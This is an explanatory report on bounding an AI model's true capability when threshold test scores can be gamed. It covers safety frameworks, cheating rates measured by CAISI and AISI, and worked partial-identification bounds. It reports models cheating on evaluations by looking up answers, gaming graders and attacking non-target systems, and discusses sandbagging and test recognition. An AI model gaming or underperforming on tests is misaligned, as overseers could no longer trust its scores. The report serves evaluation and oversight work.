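# Bounding an AI model's true capability when threshold test scores can be gamed

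## Capability thresholds, gameable scores and bounds

AI developers test their models before release and use some of the results to decide what to do next. For instance, if a model does well enough on tests of cyberattack skill, the developer may have to add safeguards before customers can use it. Public rankings also depend on test scores, and developers want their models to rank high. In each case, someone compares a score with a threshold, the score or level of capability at which the outcome under a rule, framework or ranking changes.

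Developers and models can both raise or lower a test score without changing what the model can do. Evaluators want to measure true capability, which is the share of a stated set of tasks that a model would solve by permitted means, at full effort, with stated tools, budget and preparation. When the score can be manipulated, evaluators can't tell how far it is from true capability.

Partial identification is a method for reasoning about true capability when test scores can be gamed. It comes from econometrics, the statistics of economic data, and economists associate it mainly with Charles Manski of Northwestern University. An evaluator using it works out every value of true capability that the test results and some openly stated assumptions allow, then compares that whole range with the threshold, rather than correcting the score to one best estimate.

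### What the safety frameworks do at a threshold

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most advanced AI models states which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. METR describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

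Of the three largest American developers, OpenAI ties its thresholds most closely to test scores. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

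For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance suggesting that a model may have reached the capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory study. If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action, so low scores can end the inquiry. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026. By then it had started rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

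Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an "alert threshold" below a Critical Capability Level, which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. The alert threshold may draw on test results and expert assessments, and a model should trigger it while still some way short of the Critical Capability Level. When that happens, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. The plan may include resetting the alert threshold if the company judges that the model is still far away and the risk acceptable. A model that has reached the Critical Capability Level generally needs a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the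 learned numbers needed to run a copy.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed cutoffs. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in the version list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. The policy has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none has a pass mark on a named test. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in October 2024, saying that they might miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

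Deciding whether the automated research threshold has been crossed takes considerable judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes, or merely expects, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause and the trend pointing to further acceleration. If progress without AI's help would multiply a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81, because two years of progress fit into one. In February, before this version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its earlier research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it liked.

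Anthropic's policy also requires less than OpenAI's when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must submit the report to external review. It promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it holds a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

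All these thresholds describe abilities in the world, such as helping a novice make a weapon, while a test measures success on a list of tasks. Even a score that hasn't been gamed doesn't show how well the tasks represent the ability. Bounds on true capability concern only the share of those tasks that the model could really solve.

### Which way the score gets pushed

A developer can gain from scoring low under a safety framework, even though high scores on leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, attract customers and investors. Safeguards cost money and take time, and a developer whose model reaches OpenAI's Critical level may have to halt development. Google DeepMind weighs "costs to innovation" when it decides how much security to recommend. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful competitors set the pace.

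Developers have an incentive to hide dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't mean they do. OpenAI has announced, against its own interest, that a model had reached the Critical level, and a company that hid a dangerous ability would risk a worse scandal later. Still, given the incentive, an evaluator who assumes that every score is too high, as a reader of leaderboards might, will get the direction of the error wrong where the stakes are highest.

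Gaming is any action by a developer or a model that changes a test score without changing true capability by the same amount. Cheating is gaming in which the model takes a forbidden or unintended shortcut during the test, such as reading the answer key. Sandbagging is concealing true capability and so scoring below it. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning (brief further training) by testers to bring out what a model can do.

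The model's behaviour can distort test scores, as can the company's. Training that rewards high scores can teach a model shortcuts that raise them, and a model that recognises a safety test might deliberately underperform. Anthropic concedes in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

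Scores can also be low without anyone intending it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. An outsider who saw only a low score could not tell whether the test had left out such techniques or the model had sandbagged.

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because somebody may later find a better way to prompt or equip the model. That is sensible when weak elicitation is the only thing wrong with the score. If the model passed some tasks by cheating, the score may be above its true capability, and is then a lower bound only on the model's ability to pass the test by any means. For sandbagging, the framework's listed response is to find an elicitation method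 that overcomes it or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging, but the entry gives no method for computing that bound.

### Why more test runs do not help

Evaluators usually report a score with error bars, and it is tempting to think that gaming is one more source of error which the bars could cover if they were wide enough. Error bars measure something else. Suppose a model makes $n$ independent attempts at tasks drawn at random from the stated set, and passes each with probability $p$. By luck, the share it passes will differ somewhat from $p$. The typical size of the miss, the standard error, is

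$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.5 points after 10,000. An evaluator with enough money can make this sampling error as small as they like by running more attempts.

Let $S$ be the score the test would converge to after unlimited attempts, $C$ the model's true capability, and $G$ the shift that gaming produces, so that $S = C + G$. The test measures $S$. Suppose $S$ is 60%. The model could be honest, with a true capability of 60%. It could also be able to solve 45% of the tasks and gain 15 points by cheating, or be able to solve 75% and hide 15 points by sandbagging. If the threshold is a true capability of 70%, only the sandbagging model has crossed it, but all three have the same pass rate however many attempts they make.

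Econometricians call this an identification problem. Different values of the unknown quantity imply exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. More attempts can even mislead, because the error bars narrow around 60% and a reader who takes them for uncertainty about $C$ grows more confident in a figure that may be 15 points off. To narrow down $C$, the evaluator needs other information, such as transcripts of the attempts or a second test with the shortcut closed, or an assumption about how large $G$ can be.

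### A survey in which some people do not answer

Manski developed much of his approach on the problem of missing data, and it is easiest to see in a survey. A city wants to know whether most of its residents support a new tram line. It asks 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 800 answer and 200 never reply. Among those who answer, 480 say yes.

Among the people who answered, support is 60%. The city wants the figure for everyone. Leaving sampling error aside, that figure is

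$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times q = 0.48 + 0.2q,$$

where $q$ is the share of supporters among the people who do not reply. The survey contains no information about $q$, except that a share cannot be less than 0 or more than 1. If none of the silent residents support the tram, overall support is 48%. If they all do, it is 68%. These are worst-case bounds, the bounds that result from giving every unknown answer its lowest and then its highest possible value.

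Every figure between 48% and 68% matches some possible $q$, so the survey results don't rule out any of them. These figures make up the identified set, which contains all values of the unknown quantity that fit the data and the stated assumptions, however large the sample. The bounds of 48% and 68% are also sharp, meaning the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. A range of 30% to 90% would be correct but less informative, and a range of 52% to 64% would leave out figures that the city has no grounds to exclude.

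An identified set may not include every value between its bounds. If the city knew that the silent residents all held the same view, $q$ could only be 0 or 1. Support would then be either 48% or 68%, and the sharp bounds would not change.

The interval is 20 points wide because 20% of people did not reply. Surveying 100,000 residents with the same response rate would not narrow it. Persuading half of the nonrespondents to answer would narrow it to 10 points.

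The city can currently neither confirm nor rule out that a majority supports the tram. Safety decisions often depend on whether a capability can be ruled out. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. Some weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

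To get further without more replies, the city has to assume something about the people who stayed silent.

| Assumption about the silent residents | Support among all residents | Is there a majority? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% | Undecided |
| They are no keener on the tram than those who answered | 48% to 60% | Undecided |
| Between 40% and 80% of them support it | 56% to 64% | Yes |
| They support it at the same rate as those who answered | 60% | Yes |

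The bottom row is the assumption a newspaper implicitly makes when it reports "60% support". It gives the most precise answer but is the hardest to defend, since people who ignore a survey about trams may well care less about trams. The survey cannot test this assumption either, because that would require the missing answers.

Manski called the general pattern the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible the conclusion. It is a maxim about inference, though a little logic stands behind it. Anyone who accepts the bottom row must also accept each row above it, so none of those can be less probable than the bottom one. Each also allows at least as many values of overall support. An analyst who wants a narrower interval from the same data has to pay for it with an assumption that is easier to doubt. (The two middle rows are a different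 matter. Neither implies the other, and the city would have to argue about which is more believable.)

Manski advised starting with the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much each one narrows the interval and stop when they no longer find the assumptions believable. The early intervals are sometimes too wide to be useful, which is the usual complaint, but they are wide because answers are missing. If the city assumed the problem away and reported a single number, it would know no more about the people who did not reply.

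A test run with signs of cheating resembles a resident who did not reply. The log may record a pass, but the result that the model would have got honestly is missing, and an evaluator can fill it in first as a failure and then as a success. The AI case is harder because an evaluator may not know which runs were gamed, whereas the city knows exactly who did not reply. A developer or a model may also change the score precisely because of where the threshold lies, while no resident kept quiet to hold the city's result below 50%.

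## Stating the quantity and listing what can move the score

An evaluator of an AI model must first choose which quantity to measure, whereas the city in the tram survey already knew what it wanted to find out. Different reasonable choices can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold, even if nobody games the test.

### Choosing a definition of capability

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is the starting point of an inference, though people tend to read it as a direct measurement. Anyone who takes 70% correct as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what capability is and how it shows up in a test. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to first write down those assumptions as a theory of capability, then derive the estimation method from it.

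They work this out for one known problem, which is that models answer the same question differently when its wording changes. They write the result on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's true accuracy on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the shift that comes from the particular wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance. Repeating the question in the same words cannot separate $\theta_i$ from $s(x_i)$, which is the identification problem of $S = C + G$ again, with wording in the place of gaming.

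Jo and Wilson avoid this problem by defining $\theta_i$ as the average over natural rewordings and then asking each question in many wordings. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the benchmark's original wording gave a systematically different score from the average, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Whether the original wording overstates a model's capability has no answer until someone defines capability as the average over wordings.

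The number of attempts matters at least as much. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model solves 30 of them every time, solves 40 of them on a quarter of its attempts, and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per task, it will solve 40% on average. Now give it ten attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A task that the model solves with probability $p$ then counts with probability

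$$1 - (1-p)^{10},$$

which is about 0.94 for $p = 0.25$, and the model's capability is 68%. If it has to succeed on all ten attempts, its capability is 30%. With a threshold of 50%, the model has crossed under one definition and not under the other two, and all three figures are correct.

Which score a safety evaluator should use depends on whether the person misusing the model could recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server quickly finds out whether an attempt worked and can keep trying, so the 68% is a better measure of the danger. Someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right. A best-of-ten score relies on an answer key to identify the best attempt, and this person doesn't have one.

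Tools and rules also belong in the definition. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for NIST, the US government's standards agency. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI noticed the difference only when it read the transcripts the others had posted. The two groups were measuring different capabilities with the same benchmark. CAISI has since decided to run coding tests offline, and to allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites in cybersecurity tests.

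CAISI's written rules for one cybersecurity test had a similar fault. CAISI told models not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it thought that downloading the affected program's source code was reasonable, as a human researcher would. Models that obeyed the rule therefore took a harder test than those that didn't.

An evaluator also has to decide how to score forbidden shortcuts. This choice changed METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. True capability covers only permitted means, so the larger figure doesn't measure it.

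Preparation is the part that evaluators most easily forget. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on general knowledge and 19 on mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, the gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models seem to have had more practice at that kind of question. They are better if capability means what a model does as released, but the two groups are about equal if it means what a model can do after a fixed amount of practice. Defining capability as performance after practice suits a safety evaluator who worries that somebody will obtain the model's weights and fine-tune it.

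The last thing that can move the score is the set of tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the benchmark holds only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, as NIST's *New Report* on this work points out.

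A usable definition of true capability might be the share of these 200 tasks that the released model, at full effort, would solve at least once in ten attempts, offline, with a code editor and a terminal, for at most $50 of computing per attempt, with no further training. Changing any part of this definition can change the true capability. Two evaluators who get incompatible intervals should compare definitions before attributing the difference to gaming.

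### The channels

After fixing $C$, the evaluator lists what could contribute to $G$, the shift that gaming produces. The table includes a column for how precisely the actor can control the score, because a developer who can choose a score to within a point can place it just under a threshold, while one who can only push it down will often land well below the threshold or stay above it. The entries in that column are judgements based on how each channel works, not measurements.

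| Channel | Who acts | Direction of the push | How precisely the actor can control the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the tested kind of task | Developer | Up | Roughly: the developer can watch similar tests during training, but the gain on the real test is uncertain |
| Leaked test items | Developer, often by accident | Up | Hardly at all by accident; fairly well if the developer does it on purpose |
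| Submitting only the best of several versions | Developer | Up, or down if the developer picks the worst | Closely, if the developer sees each score before choosing |
| Weak elicitation | Developer or outside tester | Down | Roughly: the tester can stop improving the set-up once the score is low enough |
| Cheating | Model | Up, but possibly down if the evaluator marks cheating as failure | Poorly: it depends on which tasks have loopholes |
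| Sandbagging | Model | Down | Unclear: closely if the model recognises the test and knows the threshold, otherwise poorly |

The shifts add up, and they can cancel out. A model that gains 10 points by cheating and loses 10 by hiding real ability gets the same score it would have got by taking the test honestly. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that nobody gamed the test.

If the evaluator cares about exactly the tasks in the benchmark, and about the model as released, then training on that kind of task raises the score and the true capability together, and $G$ does not change. Such training counts as gaming when the evaluator cares about a wider set of tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* discusses such a case. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR's test had only 14 tasks of that length, on published topics. A developer could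 buy practice material on those topics, and one or two extra passes would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. The post does not accuse anyone of this, since developers have other reasons to train on programming and security problems. A METR employee replied that the upward trend also appears with other ways of fitting the curve, which answers a separate complaint in the post about the statistics but not the one about the small number of tasks. One of the original paper's authors agreed that this small number was among the main reasons people read too much into the measure.

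Developers usually check for leaks by searching their training data for the exact text of test questions, but *BAITBENCH (2026)* lists routes that such a search can miss. For example, the training data can contain a reworded version of a test question, or a developer can query a hidden test so many times that the answers shape the model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization (2026)* reports many reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, even though its developers had tried hard to filter them out. In experiments, training on reworded questions raised scores on a set of reasoning puzzles by up to 22 points, while scores on a related control benchmark stayed flat.

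The paper recommends always reporting a control benchmark of that kind. This is good advice, but the same experiments show its limits. On a set of programming problems, the gains carried over to a second programming benchmark. Some of the improvement there was probably real learning, and comparing the two benchmarks would not have given reason for suspicion.

Weak elicitation and sandbagging are harder to quantify. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) note in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much better the model would do with a better set-up. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems (2026)* argues that evaluators must now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test, but this doesn't give them a rate of sandbagging. A task that a model failed on purpose can look like any other failure in the log,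 which makes sandbagging harder to spot than cheating, which leaves a suspicious success.

### Submitting only the best of several versions

The clearest numbers on gaming by developers come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Statisticians turn the votes into a rating, much as in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers were testing several versions of a model in private and publishing the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

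Picking the best score raises the reported score even when all the versions are equally good. If each version's score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the higher of two scores will on average be $0.56\sigma$ too high. With ten versions the excess is about $1.5\sigma$, and with 27 it is about $2\sigma$.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

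LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by picking the highest score. The simulations by Singh and colleagues don't settle how much a developer gains, because the paper gives roughly 100 points from ten versions in one place and roughly 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena also complained that the researchers had picked the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new users vote on the published model.

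As a rough check, the formula gives an excess of about $2.2\sigma$ for 50 versions, so an excess of 11 points would mean that each score had an error $\sigma$ of about 5 points. The identical copies had margins of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$ was nearer 11, and a developer with 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points until fresh votes arrived. Luck alone probably adds tens of points at the start and much less later.

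If voters really do prefer one version, its lead will persist in new votes, and LMArena considers finding that version a service to everyone. That is fair as long as the public gets the winning version. Singh and colleagues write that nothing guaranteed this, while LMArena answers that it has only ever published results for publicly available models.

A safety test would reverse the incentive. A developer who wanted to stay under a threshold could test several versions and report the lowest score, which would be too low by the same $0.56\sigma$ or $2\sigma$. An evaluator can allow for this only if they know how many versions the developer tried.

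### How often models cheat

Two government bodies have searched large numbers of test logs for cheating by models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, reports how often a model passed a task because it cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often models tried to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI shows its rates in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers.

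| Tests | What the reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles (CAISI) | Passes after finding a solution online | 0.3% of logs |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs (CAISI) | Passes after looking up the repaired code | 0.1% of logs |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs (CAISI) | Passes by satisfying the automatic grader without fixing the bug | 0.2% of logs |
| CVE-Bench, known vulnerabilities, internal version (CAISI) | Passes by causing the required effect without using the vulnerability | 4.8% of logs |
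| Cybersecurity tests of five models (AISI) | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model |

For *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI used logs it had collected for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts differ between benchmarks. Three AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the model had cheated. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked every successful cheat.

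Cheating rates varied a lot between models and between tasks, which the pooled rates don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had 2,490 logs, one for each of five models on each of 498 tasks. All five passes it found that came from gaming the grader were by OpenAI's o4-mini, whose rate was 1%, five times the pooled rate. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and the cheating was concentrated in a few of them, where several models found loopholes. Its pooled rate of 4.8% mostly reflects flaws in those tasks, so it is a poor estimate of the rate for cybersecurity tests in general.

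AISI used a single AI monitor, which read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Common methods included searching for solutions online and attacking systems that were not the target. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently that it set off a security alert.

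CAISI counts only successful cheating because it wants to know whether a score is valid, and a failed attempt does not produce a false pass. For the same reason, NIST's *Background* page to the review judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. AISI counts failed attempts too, because it asks whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, and a failed attempt is also evidence against that. Before it publishes capability results, AISI reads transcripts by hand to make sure that successful cheating has not inflated them.

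So the gap between 0.3% and 14.1% does not mean that British tests are easier to cheat on, or that models got worse between the two reviews. CAISI also saw far more attempts to cheat than successes. Every model in its Cybench review tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and all of the guesses were wrong.

Both bodies call their figures lower bounds because reviewers miss some cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how much AI monitors miss by altering the automatic checks in coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. AISI checked its monitor against cases that people had found by hand, but such a check can't include the kinds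 of cheating that people overlook. Evaluators also can't rely on asking the models, which did not reliably admit to cheating in AISI's experiments.

False alarms inflate the measured rate. CAISI staff confirmed each success, so its rates are quite safe as lower bounds. AISI refined its monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but it may still have flagged some runs wrongly.

The formulas for worst-case bounds use the gaming rate, which is the share of attempts whose recorded result differs from the honest one. Neither count measures this, and even a perfect count of successful cheats could be above or below it. A model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway, so the recorded pass would be correct. If a model wasted its budget on a failed shortcut but could have passed honestly, the recorded failure is wrong, though CAISI would not count it.

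### Whether stronger models cheat more

Studies differ on whether cheating rises with capability, so an evaluator can't safely assume that the next model will cheat at a somewhat higher rate than the last. Zhong and colleagues tested eight models on impossible tasks and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest, passed 76% of the impossible software tasks in one version of the test and 54% in another. NIST's background page cites the study for this finding. AISI found no clear trend among its five models and attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained them.

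The results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Zhong and colleagues define the cheating rate as the pass rate on impossible tasks, which counts only successful cheating. Finding a shortcut that works takes skill, so a stronger model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to try. AISI counts attempts, which depend more on inclination. Capability could easily raise the success rate of cheating while training determines how often a model tries.

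Their samples differ too. Zhong and colleagues' eight models ranged from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while AISI's five were all recent frontier models from two companies, so a trend would be harder to see among them. AISI's three OpenAI models had rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, from oldest to newest. With about 475 runs each, differences of that size could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is too large for that, and it fits AISI's explanation. Zhong and colleagues also report an exception that fits this explanation, which is that the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

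CAISI's logs give mixed evidence on whether gaming increases with capability. Only o3 and GPT-5, two of the stronger models in its review, managed to find Cybench answers online, but the weaker GPT-4o was among the models that exploited the loopholes in CVE-Bench.

A fall in the measured rate is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned to behave well in general or only when it recognises a test. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer et al., 2026) tested 11 models in scenarios designed to elicit deception, gaming of evaluations and similar behaviour. Newer generations did much better, and the researchers suggest that models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

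A model's cheating rate can depend more on its instructions than on which model it is. On one set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The change of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable problems. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect the rates it sees. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model evaluated with the same set-up, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than Sol. An evaluator who wants a cheating rate for a particular score needs to measure it with the same model, tasks and instructions that produced the score.

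## Computing worst-case bounds from suspect test runs

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 tasks at random from the stated set and gives a model one attempt at each. The model passes 310. Reviewers then read the transcripts and flag 50 attempts, 40 of them passes. A flagged attempt is one in which a reviewer or an automatic monitor found signs of gaming. The evaluator has to decide whether the model's true capability reaches a threshold of 0.65, meaning 65% of the tasks. (The figures are invented.)

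The recorded score is 310 out of 500, or 0.62, which is below the threshold. But it includes 40 passes the model may not have earned and ten flagged failures on tasks the model might have been able to solve.

### When reviewers know which attempts are suspect

The evaluator can start by assuming that the 450 unflagged attempts are honest, so that each shows what the model does by permitted means at full effort. The model passed 270 of them. Nobody knows what share of the 50 flagged attempts it would have passed honestly. If that share is $q$, and sampling error is left aside for the moment, the true capability is

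$$C = \frac{270}{500} + \frac{50}{500}\,q = 0.54 + 0.10q.$$

More generally, let $a$ be the unflagged passes as a share of all attempts and $f$ the flagged attempts as a share of all attempts. Then $C = a + fq$, and because $q$ is a share,

$$a \le C \le a + f.$$

In the example, true capability lies between 0.54 and 0.64.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that the data can't exclude any value $c$ between $a$ and $a+f$. The capability equals $c$ if the model's honest pass rate on the flagged attempts is $q = (c-a)/f$, which is a possible rate because it lies between 0 and 1. The log would be the same for any such $q$, because it records what the model did in those attempts and not what it would have done honestly. For instance, the capability would be 0.58 if the model could have honestly passed 20 of the 50 flagged attempts.

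Manski used this argument in 1989 for people whom researchers had lost track of. In his example, which Molinari (2020) retells in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, researchers interview homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them. Her version of the formula covers any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, so an evaluator can also use it for tasks with partial credit.

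The bounds don't use the recorded results of the flagged attempts. The upper bound is 0.64, above the recorded 0.62, because the model might have passed some of the flagged tasks it failed if it hadn't wasted its budget on a shortcut that didn't work. An evaluator willing to assume that it would have failed all ten of those tasks anyway can lower the upper bound to 0.62.

Discarding the flagged attempts, instead of counting them as failures or passes, leaves 270 passes out of 450, or 0.60. Using this figure assumes that $q = 0.60$, meaning that the model would have passed the flagged tasks at the same rate as the others. If the model looks for shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, $q$ is lower and 0.60 is too high. If it takes shortcuts on tasks it could easily do, because they are quicker, 0.60 may be too low. The data cannot refute the assumption of equal pass rates, as Molinari notes about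 the equivalent assumption for missing data.

Counting flagged attempts as failures gives 0.54. This rule is reasonable for a leaderboard, where nobody should gain from cheating, but in a safety test it gives the lowest, and therefore most reassuring, value in the range.

If true capability means solving a task at least once in ten attempts, one honest pass is enough to count the task as solved, however many of the other nine attempts reviewers flag. But a task with nine honest failures and one flagged attempt is unresolved, because the flagged attempt might have been the one that succeeded. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and reviewers flag one attempt on each of ten tasks that the model never honestly passed. The upper and lower bounds are then 10 percentage points apart, even though reviewers flagged only 1% of the attempts.

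### Gaming that nobody noticed

The range of 0.54 to 0.64 is below the threshold, so the evaluator can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, provided that the unflagged attempts are honest. But reviewers miss some cheating, and a deliberate failure may leave no trace in the transcript.

Suppose the evaluator allows for up to 25 further attempts that the model gamed unnoticed, in either direction. If all 25 were false passes, the lower bound falls by 25/500 to 0.49. If they were all concealed passes, the upper bound rises to 0.69. With a share $u$ of unnoticed gaming, the bounds are

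$$\max(0,\; a-u) \le C \le \min(1,\; a+f+u).$$

The threshold now lies inside the range, and the evaluator can no longer say which side of it the model is on.

Counting every flagged attempt as a pass gives 320 passes, five short of the threshold of 325. The conclusion would therefore fail if five of the 180 unflagged failures were concealed passes, far fewer than 25. Those five attempts, or 1% of the total, are the breakdown point, the smallest violation of an assumption at which a conclusion no longer follows. A reader may find the breakdown point more useful than another interval, because the reader can then ask whether the model could have deliberately failed five tasks without the reviewers noticing, rather than worry vaguely about undetected gaming.

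When an evaluator wants to show that a model is below a safety threshold, false passes that reviewers missed don't threaten the conclusion, since they would only mean that the model is weaker than it looks. But reviewers who look for cheating naturally concentrate on suspicious passes, so the evaluator would do better to have them read the unflagged failures too.

### When nobody knows which attempts were gamed

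Sometimes no one has read the transcripts, or the developer has published only a score. The evaluator may still be willing to say that the model gamed at most a share $\lambda$ of the attempts, without knowing which ones. Horowitz and Manski derived bounds for this situation in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which they published as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).

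Let $Q$ be the recorded pass rate and $p$ the share of attempts that the model gamed. Among the gamed attempts, let $w$ be the share that the log records as passes and $q$, as before, the share that the model would have passed honestly. Gaming has put $pw$ recorded passes in the place of $pq$ honest ones, so

$$C = Q + p(q - w).$$

When reviewers had flagged the suspect attempts, the evaluator knew that $w$ was 40/50 and only $q$ was free. Now both are free. If every gamed attempt was a false pass, then $q = 0$ and $w = 1$, and the true capability is $Q - p$. If every one was a concealed pass, it is $Q + p$. Since $p$ can be as large as $\lambda$, the bounds are

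$$Q - \lambda \le C \le Q + \lambda,$$

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. With $Q = 0.62$ and $\lambda = 0.10$, true capability is between 0.52 and 0.72. The model has gamed no more attempts than the reviewers flagged earlier, but the range is twice as wide, and this is the price of not knowing which attempts they were.

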